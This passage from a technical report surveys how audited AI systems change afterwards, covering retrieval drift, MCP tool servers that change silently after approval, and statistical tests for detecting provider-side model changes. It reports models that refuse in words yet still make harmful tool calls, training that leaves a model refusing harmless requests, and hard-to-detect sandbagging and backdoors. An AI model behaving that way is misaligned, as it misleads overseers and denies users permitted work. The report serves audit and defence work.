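Accuracy fell by only 1.5 points, because 46 of 800 comparisons went from right to wrong and 34 from wrong to right. For 40 of the 400 questions, the model gave the same answer both times before the expansion and a different one both times after it. For example, its answer for Darth Vader's ship changed from the Devastator to the Executor. In 35 of the 40 cases, neither answer matched the reference, so these changes did not affect the accuracy score. On another set of 200 questions, the excess disagreement was only about 2 points.

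This was one large expansion, not a series of ordinary updates. On average, only 1.19 of the eight retrieved documents stayed the same, yet most answers did not change. A retailer that edits a few returns rules should usually see less change overall, though the answers about those rules ought to change.

Studies that follow systems over time mostly track which sources they cite. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, sent 651 questions about US internet service to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity models with web search every day for 90 days. They compared how often each page was cited in different two-week periods. For ChatGPT, periods two weeks apart shared 40% of the variation in citation frequency between pages of the same website, and periods ten weeks apart shared 14%. Gemini's figures were 47% and 29%. Perplexity's fell from 22% to zero, but it cited nothing in 96% of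 its answers. Chen and Koudas attribute the drift to the engines writing new searches for every answer, but changes to the web or the models could also contribute.

Different sources don't necessarily mean different answers. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) repeated its searches about two months apart. Between the two rounds, the links in Google's AI Overviews overlapped by 18%, compared with 45% for ordinary search results, but the topics covered stayed largely the same. However, *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) made small edits to queries and found that more similar sources went with more similar answers, with correlations of 0.62 for AI Overviews and 0.55 for Gemini.

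Random variation makes such comparisons difficult. The 2025 study used temperature zero where the engine offered that setting, but the verdict still changed within five minutes for 9% to 27% of answers to yes-or-no questions. After 24 hours, the range was 10% to 28%. An auditor who asked each question once a day could easily have mistaken this instability for daily drift.

No published study appears to have repeated a safety test on a fixed model over weeks or months while its document collection changed. There is good evidence that web sources keep changing, and some evidence that changes to the collection alter a model's factual answers. Its refusals could plausibly keep changing too, but this has not been demonstrated.

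### What an audit should record and vary

*DRAGOn* (2025), which presents a benchmark built on a regularly updated collection, warns that the updates can make results impossible to reproduce. An auditor can reduce this problem by saving the search query, the retrieved passages in order and the complete prompt for each test. The record should also include the index date, the embedding model, the chunking and ranking rules, and the number of passages retrieved (k).

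Saved passages help auditors find the cause of a later change in the model's behavior. If the model behaves as before with the old passages but differently with newly retrieved ones, the cause is retrieval. Saved passages also reduce the work of a re-audit. If the prompt, model and settings haven't changed, a question that retrieves exactly the same text has the same output probabilities as before. After an update, the auditor can therefore rerun the search for every old question, which takes little compute, and retest only the questions whose passages changed.

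Old questions alone won't expose problems with subjects that new documents introduce. *RAG Meets Temporal Graphs* (2025) provides a suitable design. It uses the old questions before and after adding documents, then includes new questions whose answers depend on those documents.

To learn how retrieval affects a particular model, the auditor should keep the instruction fixed and vary the text:

| Request | Text supplied | What it tests |
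|---|---|---|
| Harmful | None | Refusals in the original audit |
| Harmful | Irrelevant | The effect of any added text |
| Harmful | On topic, without the answer | The effect of relevance |
| Harmful | Contains the answer | The effect of harmful content in the collection |
| Harmless | Harmless | Normal use |
| Harmless | Partly harmful | Needless refusals |

These tests should deliver text to the model the same way the product does, because pasted and fetched pages gave different results. Any safety filter that reads the retrieved text should also be tested with retrieval. For example, *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) compares a filter's verdicts on the same material with and without five retrieved documents.

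Adding search can change a model's answers without changing its overall refusal rate. If search undoes ten correct refusals and turns ten failures into correct refusals, the total stays the same although twenty answers changed. *HopRefusalBench* (2026) tests models with and without search and counts these two kinds of change separately.

Auditing live web search requires repeated runs, because the auditor can't freeze the web. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of generative search on Reddit, recommends reporting how much the sources overlap between runs and sampling different parts of the collection. Its results were less reproducible for small communities than for large ones. According to *Ask Again* (2026), some studies recommend seven or eight runs per question to monitor which brands and sources appear. That is far too few to detect rare harmful answers, because eight independent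 clean answers to one question only rule out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate above about 31% on that question.

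## Tools that change after they have been approved

Unlike retrieval, tools let a model act as well as read. Another company often runs the tool and can update it after the deployer has tested and approved it.

### How an agent finds and calls a tool

In July 2026 the project that maintains the Model Context Protocol (MCP) standard reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits. A program that offers tools through MCP is called a server, and it can run on the deployer's machines or the tool operator's. Under the current specification, the application asks the server for its list of tools and passes their names, descriptions and permitted inputs to the model. The model uses this text to select a tool, and the result of each call affects what it does next.

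A tool can keep its name while everything else about it changes. Suppose the retailer's assistant tracks parcels with a courier's tool. The courier can reword the tool's description, which changes when the model calls it. It can rewrite the code so that the same request returns an estimated delivery date instead of a confirmed one. It can also move the server to a new web address, perhaps one run by a contractor. Of these changes, only the new description appears in the tool list.

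Even a small change to a tool's description can make an agent perform worse. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. It gave the two city names to a tool called get-tickets, received all the trains between them and got a perfect score. The tool's updated description added that another tool could look up station codes. The tool still accepted city names, but the agent now looked up codes and searched between just two stations, and its score fell to 5 out of 10.

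Applications don't always learn of such changes quickly. The Model Context Protocol specification lets a server change its tool list. Servers that offer change notices should send them, but only to applications that have subscribed. The notices cover only the list, so changing a tool's code without changing its definition doesn't trigger one. To reduce reliance on notices, a server can also set how long an application may treat a stored copy of the list as fresh.

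### A census of the public registry

The public MCP registry is a directory where anyone can publish a server. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) collected all 21,643 servers in the registry in August 2026 and compared successive versions of the 8,900 that had published more than one. Of these 8,900, 51.1% had at some point changed the description, software packages or remote addresses they advertised. For 40.6%, at least one change was silent, and 4.2% (370 servers) moved a remote address to a different host.

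Kraishan calls a change "silent" when the server's identifiers stay the same but the meaning or destination changes. These changes are not silent in Abraham and Bucknall's stricter sense, because the registry records a version and a date for each. However, nothing alerts people who have already installed the server.

Most of the silent changes are probably harmless. About nine in ten of the servers with a silent change had a rewritten description, and Kraishan expects most of the 370 moves were routine migrations. But neither the registry nor an installed application can distinguish a migration from a takeover.

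The census measures what servers advertise and does not measure how agents behave. The registry stores a short description of each server, but none of its 72,606 version records contains a tool definition, which is the text the model reads. A server can therefore replace all its tools without the registry recording the change, or rewrite its description without changing any tool.

Kraishan also scanned the source code of 14,353 servers for security weaknesses. A manual check of 294 findings confirmed 56% of them, ranging from 17% for command injection to 93% for dependencies without a fixed version. Correcting for these errors lowers the share of servers with a serious weakness from 11.1% to about 7.6%. The drift figures don't depend on the scanner, but the link between silent changes and security weaknesses does. Servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a serious finding,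 but Kraishan did not correct that figure for false alarms or adjust it for the size and age of the code, which also predicted findings. The link is at most a reason to look more closely at a server that changes a lot.

The scanner found no overt instructions to the model hidden in tool descriptions, though it could have missed disguised ones. Ordinary maintenance is therefore more likely than an attack to make an audit out of date.

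### Choosing which servers to re-audit

*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) covers 120 snapshots of the same registry, taken over 89 days from April to July 2026. Only 3.3% of servers had changed their description after 30 days, and 6.9% after 89 days.

These rates look far lower than Kraishan's, but the two studies measure different things. Kraishan counts only servers with several versions and includes any change over a period of up to eleven months. Bharti follows every server present on a given date for a fixed period. In Kraishan's data, 3,242 servers had their descriptions rewritten, which is 36% of those with several versions but only 15% of the whole registry. Even the 15% can't be converted into a monthly rate, because the servers had been in the registry for different lengths of time.

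Daily rates are also misleading. On a typical day, 1.47% of servers changed something in their registry entry, such as a version number. If the changes fell on servers at random, the share that had changed at least once after 30 days would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.0147)^{30} \approx 36\%$$

The measured share was 11.9%, because the same servers kept changing. The busiest 5% of servers produced 61% of all changes, and three quarters never changed.

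This concentration suggests that auditors could save work by re-auditing only the servers that have changed most in the past, but when Bharti tested this policy, it missed most of the servers that changed later. Bharti ranked servers by their description changes over the first 44 or 60 days and selected the top 5%. The selection included about 20% of the known servers whose descriptions later changed, four times as many as a random selection would. It included only about 10% of all servers whose descriptions later changed, counting those that joined after the ranking.

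Using past description changes to choose which servers to re-audit is a poor substitute for checking them all, mainly because few servers have any such history. Servers that had changed their description before were 4.8 times as likely to do so again, but they made up only about 5% of servers, and the ranking of the rest is arbitrary.

Bharti recommends storing a hash, a short fingerprint of the audited text, and repeating the check whenever the hash changes. A periodic sweep of the whole registry would cover new servers and anything the hashes missed. Across the registry, the hashes would trigger about 39 new checks a day, while a weekly sweep would require about 2,700. A retailer that uses ten servers doesn't need a ranking, because it can compare all ten hashes every morning.

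In one group of servers that Bharti followed for ten weeks, registry changes became less frequent as the servers aged, falling from 20.2 per 1,000 server-days in the first week to 6.9 in the tenth. A deployer who can wait a couple of months before auditing a new server will probably get a result that stays accurate for longer.

An audit can be out of date when it is issued. Bharti's scanner had 18,543 current verdicts, of which 747 referred to descriptions no longer in the registry. About half of those 747 had been wrong from the start because the scanner was reading an old copy of the registry. These figures come from a private database, so nobody else can check them.

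Neither study shows how often widely used tools change. The registry limits descriptions to 100 characters, and the median server in Kraishan's census had one star on GitHub, the code-hosting site. Many entries may not work. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) took a random sample of 400 of the registry's locally installed servers and tried to start each one once, without login credentials. Only 48.8% of them responded properly.

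### What a changed tool does to an agent

The version histories of the servers' code are closer to what a model reads. Liu and colleagues examined 515 servers and found that 32.5% of the servers' original tools had been modified by the latest version and another 22.1% had disappeared. Like Kraishan's census, these figures cover whole histories, not a fixed period.

Liu and colleagues measured the effect on agents by having an AI model edit 123 servers in ways that imitated real updates. Twelve models attempted 201 tasks with the original servers and with versions that had gone through three and five rounds of edits. Another model scored the results from 1 to 10. After five rounds, GPT-5.4's average had fallen from 7.23 to 6.24 and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 7.22 to 6.18. Claude Opus 4.6's fell less, from 7.15 to 6.77, and a few weaker models improved slightly. Adding a tool lowered scores most,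 by 0.96 points. Rewriting a tool's description lowered them by 0.81, and removing a tool lowered them by only 0.13.

These falls may overstate the harm from ordinary updates, because Liu and colleagues wrote the tasks for the original servers and kept only those that agents could complete there. Their check with real software has a similar problem. On 86 tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 12.3% lower with older versions of real servers than with the current ones, so the version matters, but here the newer one was better. The benchmark also measures how well agents complete tasks, not whether they act safely.

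Measures of task completion can miss wrong results. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced tools with versions that had the same descriptions but returned altered values. An agent received at least one wrong value in 15 of 16 tasks, yet the benchmark recorded every task as a success. To detect this, an auditor has to compare the values with a trusted source.

### Newly granted tools

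When a tool changes, the results of tests that used it may no longer hold, but the auditor can rerun those tests. A new tool lets the system take actions that the old audit didn't test. If the retailer audits its assistant's refund advice in March and lets it issue refunds in June, the March result provides little evidence about whether the assistant will pay the right customer.

With MCP, a deployer can grant a system new tools without choosing to, because an approved server may add tools to its list. In Bharti's data, the descriptions of 861 servers included the number of tools. These numbers rose 248 times and fell 17 times, and one server went from 8 tools to 27 in a day. Publishers reported these counts themselves, but the data suggest that when a server's number of tools changes, it usually rises.

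Access to tools can also weaken refusals. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) tested five models with 2,304 prompts across different settings. The models sometimes refused an unsafe request in words but made the tool call anyway. In some cases this happened for 66% of requests that the model had refused in chat. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models with downloadable weights, where 33.6% of harmful tool calls came with a written refusal in the same turn. It also cites a study by Cartagena and Teixeira that found the same mismatch in frontier models. An auditor who reads only the replies would count these cases as refusals.

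Merely making a tool available can change how a model behaves. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that much of the change in refusals is present before anyone instructs the model to use the tool. A retailer that adds a refund tool should therefore also retest conversations that don't involve refunds.

Training a model to refuse in words is an unreliable remedy. *Before Retrieval Begins* describes a small trial in which this training made Llama-3.2-3B accept fewer harmful requests, but the model then used the tool for only 80.7% of harmless ones.

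The number of possible configurations grows quickly with each optional tool. Ten tools, each either on or off, allow

$$2^{10} = 1{,}024$$

combinations. Testing each tool alone covers ten of these and leaves about 99% untested. That matters because tools can be safe separately and unsafe together. A tool that reads customers' emails and a tool that issues refunds may each pass, but with both available, the text of an email can influence a payment. If each tool can also be in an old or a new version, the count rises to 3¹⁰, or 59,049.

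Auditors can test six well-chosen combinations of tools, rather than all of them, and still try every pair with both on, both off, and each on without the other. These tests could still miss faults that need three particular tools, so auditors should first test the combination that customers use.

Some agents also change through use, by saving notes or adding tools themselves. In Tallam's experiment, an agent's memories preserved most of a shift in style after the original instructions were restored. Notes about a tool could similarly outlast the version they describe, so an agent might remember that a courier's dates are confirmed when they are now estimates.

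Memory may also help an agent cope with changes. When Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 a memory module, its score on the most heavily edited servers rose from 6.24 to 6.71. They did not test the module on the original servers, so it may have made the agent better in general. An auditor should test an agent with memory both with and without its accumulated notes, since users interact with the version that has them.

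### Pinning, signatures and renewed consent

Deployers can keep an approved tool the same, or at least notice when it changes. Version pinning means installing one fixed version of a server and refusing updates. Deployers can also sign or hash a tool's definition to detect changes to the text the model reads, and replay test calls to detect changes in what the tool returns.

| Change | Pinned version | Signed or hashed definition | Replayed test calls |
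|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded tool description | Blocks it on a local server | Detects it | Miss it |
| New tool on an approved server | Blocks it on a local server | Detects it if the hash covers the whole list | Miss it |
| New code behind the same definition | Blocks it on a local server | Misses it | Detect it if a test input triggers it |
| New version of a dependency | Blocks it only if the dependency is pinned too | Misses it | Detect it if a test input triggers it |
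| New data from a live source | Misses it | Misses it | Detect it if a test input triggers it |
| Move to a different host | Misses it | Detects it if the record includes the host | Detect it only if the responses differ |

Pinning works only for software that the deployer runs. In Afsar's August 2026 count, 49.7% of the registry's servers were available only as hosted services, whose operators can install new code at any time. Kraishan suggests that applications at least pin the host of a remote server and warn the user if that host changes. This would catch moves like the 370 in the census, but not new code on the same host.

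Even pinned software can behave differently later. Chen, Zhang and colleagues recorded the responses of 59 tools on 16 servers, then repeated the same requests eleven times over eleven weeks. Seven tools changed their responses although the version numbers stayed the same:

- Three weather tools returned updated content, as they should.
- A tool that recommends Amazon Web Services documentation drifted until its responses reached the maximum distance from the originals.
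- Three tools returned errors in a new format after a reinstallation, because their software accepted a range of versions of another package.

None of this suggests malice, and the sample is too small to estimate how common such changes are. Pinning the other package as well would have prevented the new error format, but pinning can't last indefinitely. Liu and colleagues found that old versions often stopped working when the software they depended on changed.

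To address changes to a tool's definition, *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes that the provider sign each definition with a cryptographic key and issue a new version for every change, which the application then asks the user to approve. The signature proves who published the definition and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the code does what the definition describes. ETDI can also cover a formal specification of the tool's inputs and outputs, which would expose a new output format but not a different answer in the old format. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that providers would have to manage keys securely and that the scheme needs wide adoption.

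A deployer can get part of this benefit without the provider's help. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway*, for example, compares a tool's schema with a stored baseline and raises an alert when they differ.

Common rules are still under discussion. A draft published through the IETF, an internet standards body, covers signing and pinning tool definitions. A proposal to add tool fingerprints to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) was still open in May 2026, according to MCP Hangar's *ADR-004*. The MCP security group's charter does not settle whether a change after approval should count as a new version, a reason for re-approval or a security event.

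Renewed consent works only if one of these methods detects the change first. Its main weakness is that people may approve requests without reading them, especially if there are many. At Bharti's rates, a deployer with ten typical servers would get roughly seven requests a year if only a new registry description triggered one, and roughly fifty if any change to the registry entry did. Seven is manageable, but tool definitions may change more often than registry descriptions, and a single frequently updated server could produce far more requests than the average.

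The request also has to give the user enough information to judge it. MCP lets a server label a tool as read-only or potentially destructive, and these labels help an application decide whether to ask for confirmation, according to a March 2026 post from the Model Context Protocol project. In Afsar's sample, 58.8% of tools had no labels. The specification requires applications to distrust labels from servers they don't already trust, because an operator can label a tool wrongly. A user who sees a reworded description and no reliable label has little basis for a decision.

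Replaying stored calls comes closest to testing a tool's behaviour. If a changed tool gives different responses to 5% of inputs, 32 random test calls have about an 81% chance (1 − 0.95³²) of showing a difference. To achieve that detection rate, the check must treat any difference as a change, which produces false alarms for tools whose responses vary naturally. Chen, Zhang and colleagues mainly used a more tolerant comparison. Even with every stored request, it missed changes to 5% of inputs for 14 of 22 local tools, though stricter rules that they devised afterwards did better.

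In the agent experiment, this check reduced the number of tasks with wrong values from 15 of 16 to 9. The remaining errors came from two tools whose stored requests never triggered the altered behaviour, so repeating those requests more often would not have helped. A full check could take up to 512 calls per tool, and every legitimate update it rejected would require a new set of reference responses. Replays are also safe only for tools that just read data, such as the retailer's parcel lookup, or that have a test environment. Without a test environment, the retailer might have to issue 500 real refunds to find out whether the refund tool has changed.

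## Tests that detect a changed model from outside

An auditor can also replay stored requests to a rented model, but even an unchanged model varies its answers. The auditor therefore has to collect many answers on each date and judge whether their frequencies differ between dates by more than chance would explain.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a test of whether two output distributions are equal. If D(x) is the share of prompt x in the test set, and π₀ and π₁ are the policies on the two dates, the hypothesis of no change is

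$$D(x)\,\pi_0(y \mid x) = D(x)\,\pi_1(y \mid x)$$

for every prompt x and answer y. The earlier policy can also be a trusted copy of the model, such as weights that its developer has published. In that case the test shows whether a hosting company serves the model it advertises. Either way, the hypothesis covers only the prompts in the test set, so a change that affects other prompts can go unnoticed.

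### False alarms from repeated tests

A test at the usual 5% level gives a false alarm in 5% of comparisons when nothing has changed. An auditor who runs it every week for a year, with independent samples each time, has a

$$1 - 0.95^{52} \approx 93\%$$

chance of at least one false alarm, and should expect two or three. Hourly tests would produce about 440 a year.

A correction for multiple tests, like the one Facchini used, can keep the chance of any false alarm during the year to 5%. But with 52 tests, an alarm would require a p-value below about 0.001, which makes small changes harder to detect. The auditor also has to fix the number of tests in advance.

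Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, evaluated a common industry practice in which software repeats a test at the 5% significance level on a moving window of scores whenever a new one arrives. The procedure raised false alarms on 75% of data streams in which nothing changed. When Li introduced a change, 16 of 60 alarms came before the change.

### Comparing samples of answers

The test by Gao and colleagues needs only the text of the answers. They took 25 short passages from Wikipedia in five languages and asked the model to continue each one ten times, for up to 50 tokens. This gives 250 answers per sample. To measure how alike two answers to the same prompt are, the software counts the positions at which they have the same token. It then calculates three averages, A for pairs within the first sample, B for pairs within the second and C for pairs that take one answer from each. The test statistic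 is

$$A + B - 2C$$

which estimates a distance known as the maximum mean discrepancy. If nothing has changed, answers from different samples are as alike as answers from the same sample, and the result is close to zero. If answers match at 12 positions on average within each sample but at only 10 across the samples, it is 12 + 12 − 20 = 4. To see whether chance could produce a 4, the software can shuffle the answers between the two samples many times and count how often the shuffled data give a value at least as large.

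In simulations with five open models, the test had a median power (the share of real changes it detects) of 77.4% against quantized models, whose weights have lower numerical precision, and watermarked models, whose text carries a hidden statistical pattern. Power was much lower for the mildest quantization, from 32 to 16 bits. The test always detected a swap between unrelated models, and it detected a swap between close relatives, such as two versions of Llama, about three times in four.

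The test also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even when the training data was computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. This result fits the earlier evidence that a narrow update changes answers on unrelated subjects, and it means an auditor can notice an update without guessing what the provider trained on.

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints, each a Llama model served by a particular company. Eleven, including all of Perplexity's, gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had published. Each test cost less than $1. One of the paper's authors co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, though the team says it shared no results with providers before publication.

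### Tracking log probabilities

Some APIs return the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely tokens, along with the token the model chose. These log probabilities contain much more information than the answer alone. A model that answers "yes" with a probability of 90% on one date and 80% on another will usually give the same answer both times, but its log probability for "yes" will have fallen from −0.11 to −0.22.

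Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use this to monitor a model with the single letter "x" as the prompt and a single token of output. The log probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, because the servers process requests in batches of different sizes and on different machines. The method therefore compares averages over N requests on each date:

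$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

Here n is the number of different tokens returned, and the two terms are token i's average log probability on each date. If a token is missing from one reply's list, the software fills in the lowest value on that list, because the true value cannot be higher. An invented example with three tokens shows the calculation:

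| Token | Average before | Average after | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "x" | −0.22 | −0.30 | 0.08 |
| "X" | −1.90 | −1.60 | 0.30 |
| "Hello" | −3.00 | −3.10 | 0.10 |

The differences add up to 0.48, so S is 0.16. To get a p-value, the software pools the replies from both dates, then repeatedly splits them at random into two groups of N and recalculates S. If 20 of 10,000 random splits give an S of 0.16 or more, the p-value is 0.002. This permutation test requires no assumption about how the log probabilities vary.

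Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange to compare detection methods. They took five open models with up to 8 billion weights and made 58 slightly altered versions of each by fine-tuning it, deleting some weights or adding random noise to the weights. Their main measure is the AUC, the chance that a comparison with an altered model gives a higher test statistic than a comparison of the original with itself. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection.

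Log probability tracking scored 0.915, compared with 0.670 for the test by Gao and colleagues. It could reliably detect the removal of one weight in 1,024, while the other test could do so only when half of the weights were removed. Repeating 100 multiple-choice algebra questions scored 0.878. The margins of error for this test and log probability tracking overlap, so the clearest advantage of log probability tracking over the algebra test is its lower price. At GPT-4.1's prices, sampling log probabilities every hour costs $0.14 a year and repeating the algebra questions costs $332. None of the methods was good at detecting LoRA fine-tuning, which changes the weights much less than ordinary fine-tuning does.

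The method's low cost allowed Chauvin and colleagues to query 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months in 2025. They compared each set of 24 replies with the previous 24 and reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. The strict threshold probably missed many smaller changes. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 were to models with downloadable weights, which users might expect to stay the same.

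None of the suspected changes was on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. At the average rate there would have been about six, so OpenAI's own service seems to have been more stable than most. But those endpoints were observed for a combined total of only 6.9 years. If changes occur independently and at a constant rate, seeing none in that time is still compatible with a rate of up to about 0.4 changes per endpoint per year. The data also end in December 2025, so they cover only the first months of the year over which Facchini saw GPT-4.1's biases shift. Azure, which also hosts OpenAI models, had two suspected changes on four endpoints, including one change on GPT-4o.

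The researchers asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius would not share details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. No provider confirmed a particular change, so it remains unknown how many of the 37 were model updates.

### Prompts on which two tokens nearly tie

Only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return log probabilities. For the rest, Chauvin and colleagues developed border-input tracking (B3IT), which needs only the first token of each answer. A border input is a prompt for which two tokens are almost equally likely to begin the answer.

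Such prompts are most useful at a low temperature. A model gives each possible token a score, and the temperature T controls how strongly the choice favours the highest one. If only two tokens matter and the first leads by a gap g, its probability is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-g/T}}$$

Suppose two tokens are exactly tied and a small update raises the first token's logit 0.01 above the second's. At a temperature of 1, the probability of the first token goes from 50% to 50.25%, which an auditor would need hundreds of thousands of answers to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it goes from 50% to more than 99.99%, and a handful of answers is enough. On ordinary prompts, low temperature hides the update instead, because if one token's logit leads by 2, the model outputs that token every time both before and after the update.

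Exact ties should almost never happen, but they are common in practice because computers round the scores and the calculations vary slightly between requests. The method has three steps:

1. Send many one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero, and keep five that produce more than one answer.
2. Send each of the five another 50 times to record how often each answer occurs.
3. At every later check, send each prompt three times and calculate the total variation distance between the new and the recorded frequencies, averaged over the five prompts.

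On an expanded version of TinyChange with nine models and even smaller changes, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The best competing method that used only text, a temperature-zero version of the test by Gao and colleagues, reached 0.88 but cost $67 a year. B3IT still reached 0.87 on models changed by a single step of fine-tuning.

In a trial, the researchers found border inputs for up to 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. Some of these required the model to generate reasoning tokens first, and the method failed on two endpoints where the provider hid the reasoning. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), who describe a competing monitor in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, note that border inputs are specific to one version of a model, so an auditor may have to search for new ones after every change.

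An earlier trial monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. That is about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the log probability study. But with only eight events, the true rate could be from about one to five, and the two studies used different endpoints and thresholds.

One of these eight changes has a documented cause, which none of the 37 earlier cases had. On 29 January 2026 Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512 and recorded this in its public changelog. Chauvin points out in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* that the new model is an entirely different one. Two other changes, both to the same DeepSeek model at other hosts, may have been similar replacements.

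### Betting that a behaviour has changed

The tests described so far detect a change in a model's answers to arbitrary prompts. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) presents a test for change in a behaviour the auditor chooses, such as toxicity. The auditor sends the same prompts to the old and new models, and a scorer rates every answer between 0 and 1. The auditor then tests whether the two sets of scores differ by more than a tolerance ε.

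The test also solves the problem of repeated checking by treating evidence as money in a betting game. An imaginary gambler starts with €1 and bets on every prompt that the two models' scores differ. If the scores don't differ, the odds are fair and no strategy can make money on average. So if the gambler becomes rich, the models probably differ.

Suppose each bet multiplies the gambler's money by 1.2 if the new model's answer is the more toxic of the two and by 0.8 if it is the less toxic. If the models are equally toxic, both outcomes are equally likely, and the expected multiplier is

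$$0.5 \times 1.2 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 1$$

If the new model's answer is more toxic 60% of the time, the money grows by about 2% per prompt and typically reaches €20 after about 150 prompts. By a theorem called Ville's inequality, the chance of ever turning €1 into €20 in a fair game is at most 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore check after every prompt, stop at any time and raise an alarm at €20, with an overall false alarm risk of at most 5%. Limiting that risk to 1% would require a threshold of €100.

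In the actual test, a small neural network learns from earlier prompts how to bet on the next ones. If b and b′ are the scores of the old and new models' answers and φ is the network's output, the money W changes as follows:

$$W_t = W_{t-1} \times \frac{1 + \phi(b_t) - \phi(b'_t)}{e^{\varepsilon}}$$

Dividing by e to the power ε reduces the gambler's return on every bet. The gambler can make money in the long run only if the difference between the models is large enough to outweigh that reduction, so small changes don't raise an alarm.

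Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three models to be toxic and saved ten versions of each during training. With its tolerance for change set to zero, the test detected even the Llama version closest to the original almost 80% of the time within 2,000 prompts, and it needed fewer prompts to detect more toxic versions. When both sets of answers came from the same model, the test raised a false alarm less than 5% of the time. In another experiment, training on ordinary tasks increased toxicity. The most toxic model, trained on tasks such as describing code and detecting stereotypes, was more toxic than a model deliberately trained to refuse less.

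The tolerance ε is difficult to choose because it measures a distance between score distributions, while an audit standard would usually limit a failure rate. Richter and colleagues suggest setting ε by comparison with a change the auditor already accepts. For toxicity, they used the distance between Llama with its normal settings and Llama with different sampling settings.

The result also depends on the scorer. Established classifiers exist for toxicity, but Richter and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to score deception or deliberate underperformance reliably from a prompt and an answer. The scorer is often another company's model, which may also change. Li suggests regularly using it to score a fixed set of answers that people have already rated. Because the answers stay the same, their scores can change only by chance or because the scorer has changed. When Li replaced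 one Gemini model with another as the scorer, this check detected the switch in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the system under test.

### Access, cost and sensitivity

The table compares the four methods. Except for the last, the costs are for a year of hourly sampling at GPT-4.1's prices.

| Method | What the auditor needs | Cost | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Text of the answers | $146 (25 requests an hour) | AUC of 0.670 on TinyChange |
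| Log probability tracking | Log probabilities | $0.14 (one request an hour) | AUC of 0.915 on TinyChange |
| Border-input tracking | First token of the answers, low temperature | $2.20 (15 requests an hour) | AUC of 0.9 on the expanded TinyChange |
| Behavioural shift test | Text of old and new answers, a scorer | Not reported | Nearly 80% for the least altered Llama version, within 2,000 prompts |

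The $0.14 price looks slightly better than it is, because it pays for only one request an hour. A comparison of two sets of 24 replies therefore spans two days, whereas B3IT's $2.20 pays for a complete check every hour. The price difference hardly matters to a company with a few models, because both sums are trivial.

The behavioural shift test is affordable too. At the prices these papers use, 2,000 new answers of 100 tokens each would cost about $2.50, and having a strong model score them along with 2,000 old ones would cost about $6. The test also needs answers from the old model, which is a greater obstacle because that model may no longer exist. The auditor should therefore save several thousand answers at the first audit. The guarantee against false alarms assumes fresh data at every step, so each new comparison uses up some of the saved answers.

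### What an alarm means

Changes unrelated to the model's weights can set off the cheaper tests. Leshin and colleagues run a monitor that sends 800 short requests to an endpoint every few hours and accumulates evidence over time with a statistical method based on betting. In December 2025 it raised an alarm about a model hosted by Parasail. The company confirmed that it had switched to another hardware supplier after a machine failed. This is one of the few alarms that a provider has explained, and nothing suggests that the answers got worse.

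In the log probability study, one suspected change at the hosting company Chutes altered the text of the tokens but not their probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues think the cause was a superficial change in how the software converts the model's output into text. They don't regard such alarms as errors, since any systematic change can affect whether others can reproduce a result. That position is reasonable for a researcher, but an auditor who had to repeat a bias audit after every hardware repair would disagree.

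Some endpoints change so often that auditors can't use alarms to decide when to repeat an audit. In November 2025, nearly every check of a Kimi model on DeepInfra raised an alarm, while checks of the same model on its developer Moonshot's own service raised none.

A large statistical distance is also only a rough guide to a change in quality. Gao and colleagues found that the distance between pairs of endpoints accounted for about 39% of the variation in their accuracy differences on programming tasks. Some pairs were far apart even though both endpoints solved almost nothing, because there are many ways to write a wrong program. No similar figure exists for refusals or bias, which audits examine more often.

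Even the behavioural shift test doesn't show whether a change is bad. In one experiment, it compared Llama's translations with those of Aya, a model made for many languages. It found a difference in nearly every run after only 100 examples, because Aya's translations were much better. An auditor who wants an alarm only when a model gets worse also has to check the direction of the shift.

The absence of an alarm is weak evidence too. When Anthropic put a new safety filter on Fable 5 without changing its weights, the letter "x" would probably have received the same reply as before, while some risky requests would not have. Faults that affect only some requests are also hard to detect. A fault like Anthropic's routing error of 2025, which at its worst reached 16% of Sonnet 4's requests, can move the distribution of answers by at most 0.16, but B3IT's field trial counted a change only when the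 average distance rose above 0.5. Richter and colleagues warn that their test isn't designed to find backdoors, which are harmful behaviours that appear only after a particular cue.

### From an alarm to a new audit

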